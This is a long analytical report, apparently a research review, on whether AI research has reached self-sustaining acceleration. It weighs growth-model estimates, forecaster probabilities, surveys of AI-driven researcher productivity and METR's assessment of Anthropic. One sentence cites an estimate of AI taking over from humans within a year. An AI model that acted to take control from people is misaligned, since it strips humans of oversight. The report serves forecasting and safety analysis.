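*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the paper measures how far the companies responded by using more compute per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

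Whitfill and Wu then accounted for experiments needing more compute as models grow. They replaced the compute input with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In their model, any elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff and no help from AI, a condition they find implausible.

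Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute directly, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate dropped to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices another way, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

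A mild bottleneck is more plausible than an elasticity of zero. If the elasticity were zero and experiments were already the scarce input, the present product would be close to zero. OpenAI would then have had little reason to move so much compute into coding inference, because extra labour would have added nothing to its research. A mild bottleneck would lower the response of effort to capability somewhat today, and by more as AI labour becomes abundant.

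### Algorithms that need scale

The fitting also assumes that better algorithms help equally in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Other changes, such as a newer method for adjusting the network during training, gave about the same gain at every size.

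Some of the apparently steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs, which the threshold does not allow. Tadepalli calculates from the same research that improvements between 2012 and 2023 multiplied efficiency by 6,930, but that only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, did not depend on scale. Replacing the threefold rate in the condition with this one reduces the product to about 0.05.

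That figure is too low for a laboratory that already has a large stock of chips. If that stock stopped growing, the laboratory could still train at today's scale and benefit from any new algorithm that works at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite separate rates from Gundlach's work, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The frontier rate gives a product of 0.47 and, with a spread of 0.7, a probability of about 14%. That probability may be too high, because the frontier was moving while the rate was measured.

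### What other growth models estimate

Tadepalli ran his model on 200,000 combinations of inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence, and 49% of them led to self-sustaining acceleration. He says this share is not a probability, because the ranges only span the evidence and much of the data is weak.

His efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He calculates it by comparing the growth of inference efficiency with the growth of research staff. For the capability return, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work left to humans.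 The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress lead to acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The result also depends on how research effort is measured. If the measure includes experimental compute as well as research staff, effort grows faster, and the efficiency return drops from 1.07 to 0.8.

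The capability side may be weaker than it looks, because it uses test tasks to represent research. Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research work, in which models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. July was close to the seven-month average. If AI's performance on real research tasks is improving this little, a trend from METR's tests will overstate how fast AI is taking over research. But OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, and seven months is a short period.

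Tadepalli's condition concerns where progress eventually leads, so a draw can meet it through acceleration that begins years from now, even if AI has not crossed the threshold today. His 49% therefore would not measure the probability that AI has already crossed the threshold, even if every input were exact.

Two reports from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, make the stronger assumption that AI has fully automated AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would then keep accelerating. Tadepalli lists their estimate of the return to research as between 1 and 4, at or above the break-even value of 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a return of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic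 scale puts 58% of it above 1.

With full automation, the return to research alone decides the outcome in the standard model. Today the other two factors multiply to only about 0.56, so a return slightly above 1 is not enough. We can still use estimates of the return from this literature to test today's condition. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Multiplying these by 0.56 gives 0.47, 0.71 and 1.06. Only the last is above the threshold of 1, and the return used to calculate it has a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

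Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises another model, fitted by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, and they conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This counts against an explosion but doesn't rule one out, since every model in this section already assumes that ideas get harder to find.

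Naam's own calculation is about the present and is much less favourable than Cunningham and colleagues'. He concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where the threshold is 1, that puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, the same range as the estimates based on labour's share of effort and on inference spending. With a spread of 0.7, the probability that AI has already crossed would be about 1% at most. Naam concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Widening the spread to 1.0 to allow for that gives a probability between 1% and 5%.

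## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given?

No survey, forecasting panel or individual forecaster appears to have published a probability that AI has already crossed the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration. Nearly all the published probabilities are for other events by future dates, such as a tripling in the pace of AI progress or an AI that can do all AI research without people. Deriving a present probability from them means assuming how the forecast event relates to the threshold and how the forecaster would spread the probability over the months before the deadline.

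### Forecasts of faster progress

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR calls experts, and ten superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on general questions. Each participant gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean AI progressing at least three times as fast as it did then.

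Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms by measuring how much more compute developers would have needed to match a later model using the algorithms they had when they built an earlier one. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. To compare models of very different ability, METR told participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' economic value.

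The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both are fragile, because a median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person's change of mind can shift it noticeably. METR also reports that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Some participants' written reasons suggested that they had understood the terms differently.

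Tripling the pace is also different from crossing the threshold. A company could triple the pace by buying far more chips, which would count under METR's definition but would not be self-sustaining acceleration. A self-sustaining acceleration could also start too slowly to triple the pace by 2029. The participants thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely and expected the biggest speed-up in improvements made after a model's main training run, so their answers are mostly about software. A steady threefold pace would have to begin by January 2027 to last two years before 2029, and a later start would require even faster progress.

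METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about whether AI would become that good than about what would follow. Both still thought a tripling by 2029 was unlikely. Under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, METR's experts thought a tripling was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

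The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability for a date that has since arrived, November 2026. The group simulates AI progress many times, drawing parameter values from ranges that reflect its members' individual views. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that the August 2026 version gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress. After METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data that autumn, the group estimated that the factor was 1.7. This estimate covers the speed of progress, not whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

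### Forecasts of automated research

Individual forecasters more often give dates for an AI that could take over AI research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes him defining this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The technology site The Decoder reported that month that he also gave about 30% for 2027. Both numbers are one person's judgement, based on public evidence that AI can write code, do research tasks such as designing kernels, and manage other AI systems.

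Clark's wording leaves open whether the AI only has to be able to build its successor or a company must also let it do so. Either way, he is not forecasting self-sustaining acceleration. The post that quotes him also cites Arun Rao, who objects that automating pieces of AI research is far from running the whole process of building a frontier model.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By April 2025, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028, although 2027 was still the year he thought most likely. In December, *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly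 earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change.

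They reached these dates partly by extending trends. Extending the improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks give late 2027, and its staff's estimates of how much AI helps their own work give mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its simulation in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR's study implied, and the median in those runs is February 2027.

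That last date needs the most caution. The simulation had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the runs that matched it depend on unusual combinations of parameters. If the speed-up is real, the model was probably wrong somewhere, and the same fault may affect those runs too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

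Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Writing on 18 November, he argued that many forecasters were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. That month, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the chance of AI taking over from humans within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as reported in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), but a takeover requires much more than accelerating research.

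Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in another post, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She gave no probability, and the threshold concerns only the speed of progress.

### Wider expert opinion

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, had a much larger sample in its 2023 survey, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Given five bands of probability, a majority chose "about even chance" or higher. However, the argument assumes nearly complete automation, so a respondent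 could find it convincing and still be certain that no such process has begun.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster, until the process is "self-sustaining and no longer requires human intervention". This definition resembles this report's threshold but also requires full automation. The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted, but did not ask for a probability.

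Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Yet 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 participants must have done both, so concern about automated research does not imply confidence in explosive growth. These counts depend on interpretation. Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for several questions, including how serious participants thought the risk was, and one researcher developed the other categories alone.

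The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month and asks them for probabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a survey round about how AI will affect AI research and the leading companies. The institute designed the round to test the belief that using AI to improve AI will make capabilities explode, but the questions were about future developments.

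*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of its forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI laboratories about imminent superintelligence. Across all questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A larger panel would give a more stable median but would not settle that disagreement.

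### Wording, selection and shared sources

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, and when AI could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for the first question and in 2116 for the second. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. When wording can matter this much, the difference between METR's 20% and someone else's 60% for a different event is hard to interpret.

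Readers can also mistake what a number means. According to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one LEAP result because the question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement. Someone who is certain that AI progress will be rapid but expects only 30% of the panel to agree should answer such a question with 30%.

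More precise wording helps only up to a point. A forecasting researcher in Field and colleagues' study said that the more concrete proposed legal limits on AI are, the less they capture the explosion people worry about. Forecasting questions have the same problem. METR could define a threefold rise in effective compute fairly exactly, but the definition counts purchased chips, so the rise need not come entirely from AI improving itself.

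In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can predict equally high scores and still expect it much later.

The results depend on who answers as much as on what they are asked. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. They sought out people with contrarian views, but researchers who consider the subject a waste of time are still less likely to write about it or agree to an hour-long interview.

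Even within this group, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants explained that company researchers see progress first-hand, but their employers need to impress investors, and that academics who take the idea seriously can look like cranks. An average of the group's views therefore depends heavily on how many of each the interviewers recruit.

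People who volunteer a probability in public are probably even less representative. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who were sceptical of METR's study. They objected that Anthropic had redacted too much of the evidence, or that its spending on compute was growing faster than its models' capabilities. Objections like these don't include a probability, so lists of published forecasts omit them.

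Press reports can make agreement among experts look stronger than it is. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 researchers interviewed said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues reported only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as the natural consequence of automation.

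The forecasters agreed on early dates in November 2026 because many of them were reacting to the same METR study. Lifland and colleagues name it as their main reason, Mowshowitz describes others revising their views because of it, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, credits it with changing experts' minds. METR got its data from Anthropic, Clark's employer. If those data are misleading, the forecasts will all be wrong, so five people who moved their dates after reading the study add little evidence beyond the study itself.

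Some connections are older. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding, and some participants in Field and colleagues' study cited the same measure. Clark also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose estimates of the return to research are among the more favourable to an explosion. METR has also produced evidence on the other side. Cunningham, who works there, is the lead author of a paper concluding that the feedback is currently too weak. People who work together can disagree, but when they agree, their views are not independent evidence.

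### From a dated forecast to the present

Clark's forecast shows what it takes to get from a deadline to a probability about today. The calculations below are arithmetic on his figures, and Clark has not endorsed the results. From the start of May 2026 to the end of 2027 is 20 months, and seven of them had passed by the start of December 2026. Suppose that the event, if it has not happened yet, is equally likely to happen in each month. A 30% chance over 20 months leaves a 70% chance that it does not happen, so the share that falls in the first seven months is:

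1 − 0.7^(7/20) ≈ 12%

The monthly chance may instead start at zero in May and rise in a straight line as AI improves. The accumulated risk then grows with the square of the elapsed time, and the share is much smaller:

1 − 0.7^((7/20)²) ≈ 4%

Clark's two figures together support 4% over 12%. His second figure is "60%+" by the end of 2028. Over the 32 months to that date, a constant monthly chance would give only 43%, while a rising one gives 60%. The close match is partly luck, because "60%+" is not an exact figure and the chance need not have been exactly zero in May.

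Either result makes sense only for an event that could have happened without anyone noticing. If everybody would notice the event, such as a company announcing a model that AI had built alone, and no announcement had come by December, the chance that it had already happened would be zero, and the whole forecast would apply to the remaining months. With a hidden crossing, the lack of news is weak evidence, so most of the 12% or 4% remains. If outsiders would have had an even chance of noticing a crossing by now, the lack of news would reduce 12% to about 6% and 4% to about 2%.

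Full automation of research is fairly easy to notice, at least from inside a company, because the staff know whether they still choose the experiments. Self-sustaining acceleration is hidden, and Clark gave no forecast for it. Applying his 30% to it therefore assumes that it is exactly as likely as full automation and equally likely to come early.

It is more reasonable to assume that people would notice full automation, and to ask how long before it the acceleration would begin. If the acceleration always began six months earlier, AI would have crossed the threshold by December 2026 in every case where full automation arrives by the start of June 2027. The table gives the probability that AI had crossed the threshold by December for different lead times, using Clark's 30% and assuming that full automation had not happened by then.

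| Acceleration begins before full automation by | Constant monthly chance | Rising monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 4% |
| 6 months | 10% | 10% |
| 12 months | 19% | 24% |
| 18 months | 27% | 40% |

The length of the lead matters more than the pattern of monthly chances. These figures also assume that the acceleration always comes first. If it came first in only half of the cases, they would all be half as large. Including the chance that an acceleration has begun but will fade before AI takes over all the research would raise them somewhat.

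The same step gives a much higher probability with the AI Futures Project's most aggressive date. If the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, a lead of only three months puts the crossing before December 2026 in about half of the simulated runs. With the group's mid-2028 date, which comes from staff estimates of uplift, the lead would have to be about a year and a half to give the same probability. Forecasters could narrow this range by estimating the lead, which is the time between the point when progress would keep accelerating even with staff and chips frozen and the point when AI can do all AI research.

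## How much does AI raise researchers' productivity?

By mid-2026, AI had probably made Anthropic's researchers between 1.6 and 3 times as productive as they would have been without it. This figure has the weakest evidence of any input to the growth models. Direct estimates range from a slowdown in a 2025 trial to a twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026. AI improved a great deal between those dates, but the methods also measure different things.

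### What researchers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording.

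METR expected this gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. Measured by time saved, the week's work goes 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth very little. The input to the growth models is the gain in useful research, so the answers about value matter more.

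Even those estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people with unusual views on AI may have been more willing to. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had overestimated AI's help in the past, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. But few respondents can have had access to the unreleased models that staff at AI companies use, so the gain inside those companies may be larger.

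In a March 2026 Anthropic poll, 130 members of the company's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic published the poll in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that staff still think of the tasks they now do with AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

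Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. It wants Anthropic to publish its leaders' own estimates, and would prefer a third party to question the staff. METR (2026) had similar doubts about the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

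The evidence for the twelvefold figure is even weaker. The Indian Express reports that it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, in which staff using the most capable internal model reported it as their average gain. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. METR collected these answers for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and treated them as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff had put little effort into answering, and that a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In response to the assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,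 research group says*.

### What happened in randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without asking people to imagine how long their work would have taken without it. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%, according to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

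In terms of uplift, the developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's fourfold figure to 2.7. However, there is no good reason to think that people overstate their speed by the same factor when AI speeds them up a lot as when it slows them down slightly.

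The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the slowdown may reflect their inexperience with AI. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, including Claude Code, but selection bias made the data unreliable. *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study* (Moon, 2026) reports that developers chose the tasks they preferred, and that METR announced a new design in February 2026. If developers hold back the tasks they least want to do by hand, the trial will miss the cases where AI helps most and understate the gain. This problem gets worse as AI improves. The trials also get more expensive, because someone still has to do half of the tasks without AI.

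### From more code to more research

Code output can be measured without asking researchers to judge their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as it had before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the increase still implies that AI more than doubled productivity.

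People usually doubt such a claim because coding is only part of the job. If coding is half the work, making it four times as fast raises overall productivity by a factor of only 1.6, and even instant coding would no more than double it. But this calculation assumes that people keep doing coding and other work in the same proportions.

Kwa's reply is that researchers reallocate their effort. Someone who still spends half the week coding now produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else. The value of that mixture depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which uplift is:

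(increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers spend half their time coding, a fourfold increase in code gives a productivity uplift of 2 instead of 1.6, and Anthropic's eightfold increase gives 2.83.

The eightfold increase in code is also evidence about the formula. If extra code were useless without more of the other work, researchers would have had no reason to more than double their code output. They produced eight times as much, so the extra code must have been worth something to them, assuming they use their time sensibly.

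Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If it is 0.5, which makes code a poor substitute for other work, the eightfold increase means that researchers write code 23 times as fast but now spend only 17% of their time on it, putting the time they save into other work. The uplift is then 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they write code only 4.8 times as fast but spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91. The estimate barely changes because when extra code is worth less, researchers spend less time writing it, so they must write it faster to produce the same amount.

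The result is much more sensitive to the share of work that was coding before researchers adopted AI. Kwa uses 50% because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the true share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how its researchers spent their time before and after they adopted AI.

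### When the extra code is worth less

So far the calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable, but AI probably speeds up routine code more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had some tasks where they could use AI and some where they couldn't, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks where they could. Kwa's central estimate from that range is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much real code and an uplift of around 2.

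Some of the new code may hardly matter to research. Kwa gives the example of a METR tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. At Anthropic, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have done it by hand, and more reliable software for customers does not necessarily lead to better models. People may also write more code simply because it has become more fun.

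Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, objects to inferring so much from a single number. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. By Kwa's formula, the uplift would then be 1.6.

Kwa's best answer is that the recent growth in code per person can't come mainly from AI writing wordier code. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models don't seem much wordier. But the growth could still come from code of little value, which is more tempting to produce as coding gets easier. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but it depends on researchers judging well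 which code to write, and the code count doesn't test that.

His figures also assume that AI helps only with code. If it makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. The estimate would reach the fourfold gain from the March poll only if AI made all the other work, including planning experiments and discussing results, twice as productive. Some of that work has certainly become faster, but a doubling seems unlikely because Anthropic itself reported that the gains in that period were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

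### From the researcher to the laboratory

A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because it also needs chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is researcher productivity to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold increase in researcher productivity makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an increase of about 3.5-fold. If AI makes half the work four times as fast and nobody reallocates effort, researchers become 1.6 times as productive and the laboratory becomes about 1.3 times as fast.

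This would explain how Anthropic could have an uplift above two and still say in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. The formula also makes the twelvefold figure hard to believe. An uplift that large would by itself make research nearly four times as fast, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace.

Organisations also lose some of the gain because their capacity is limited. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so a researcher can produce twice as many proposals without doubling the number that get tested. But measures of individual uplift leave out research that AI does by itself. Anthropic told METR that this contribution was still minor in October, with some signs that it would soon grow, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential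 RSI in 2027*.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Direct tests help show which parts of the work AI can speed up. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training runs. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which most research lacks.

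Choosing the next step in a research project is a better test of judgement. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but the models did so only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move was strong. If every decision were like one or the other, more than two-thirds would have to be detours for Claude to choose better than the researcher most of the time.

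In both cases, the scoring is flawed because the Claude judge had the outcome of the human's choice but not of the alternative, which nobody had tried. This favours the model when the human's choice went badly and the human when it went well. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models were scored on the same moments.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code completes the work that staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges success here too, and it may miss mistakes that a researcher would find later. Staff also choose the tasks. They may avoid ones that Claude would fail, which would make the rate look too high, or assign harder ones as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement.

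### How fast uplift rises with capability

Biased surveys can still be useful because the threshold depends on the growth of uplift rather than its level. If people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, comparing their answers over time cancels out the error.

Three of the measures have been repeated. Answering the same question, METR's respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. Anthropic's code count rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's simplest formula, that means uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8. The estimate from the staff polls rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October.

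Claude models have gained roughly one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025, and Anthropic's internal models may recently have improved about twice as fast. The table shows rough estimates of how much each point added to uplift at either pace.

| Measure | Period | Uplift | Gain per point, at 1 point a month | Gain per point, at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 | 4% | 2% |
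| Anthropic's code count | Late 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 10% | 5% |
| Anthropic's staff polls | March to October 2026 | 4 to 12 | 16% | 8% |

Only the staff polls reach the 15% that the growth models require, and only at the slower pace, where they give 16%. That figure falls to about 9% after allowing for experiments, using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour.

The polls are the least trustworthy of the three, because their bias may well have grown. Someone who has not written code by hand for months has little idea how long it would take. The informal October poll may also have drawn different people from the one in March. METR's survey used the same wording for both dates, but respondents had to remember what AI had done for them a year earlier, and most worked outside the leading companies. The code count avoids these problems and suggests that uplift at Anthropic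 has been rising faster than METR's survey implies. That rise is still too slow to meet the requirement unless the value of AI's other contributions has also been growing quickly.

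## Has AI development sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI's own contribution to the research is probably the main reason. The evidence comes from METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. METR assessed uplift and also how quickly the models improve, which is more relevant to the threshold. But it studied only one company, and most of the evidence that persuaded it is not public.

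### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR's list of what it received, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased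 models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could say that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

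METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same documents might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't judge how different. They can examine the published benchmark analysis more closely than any other part of the case.

### How much faster the models improve

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

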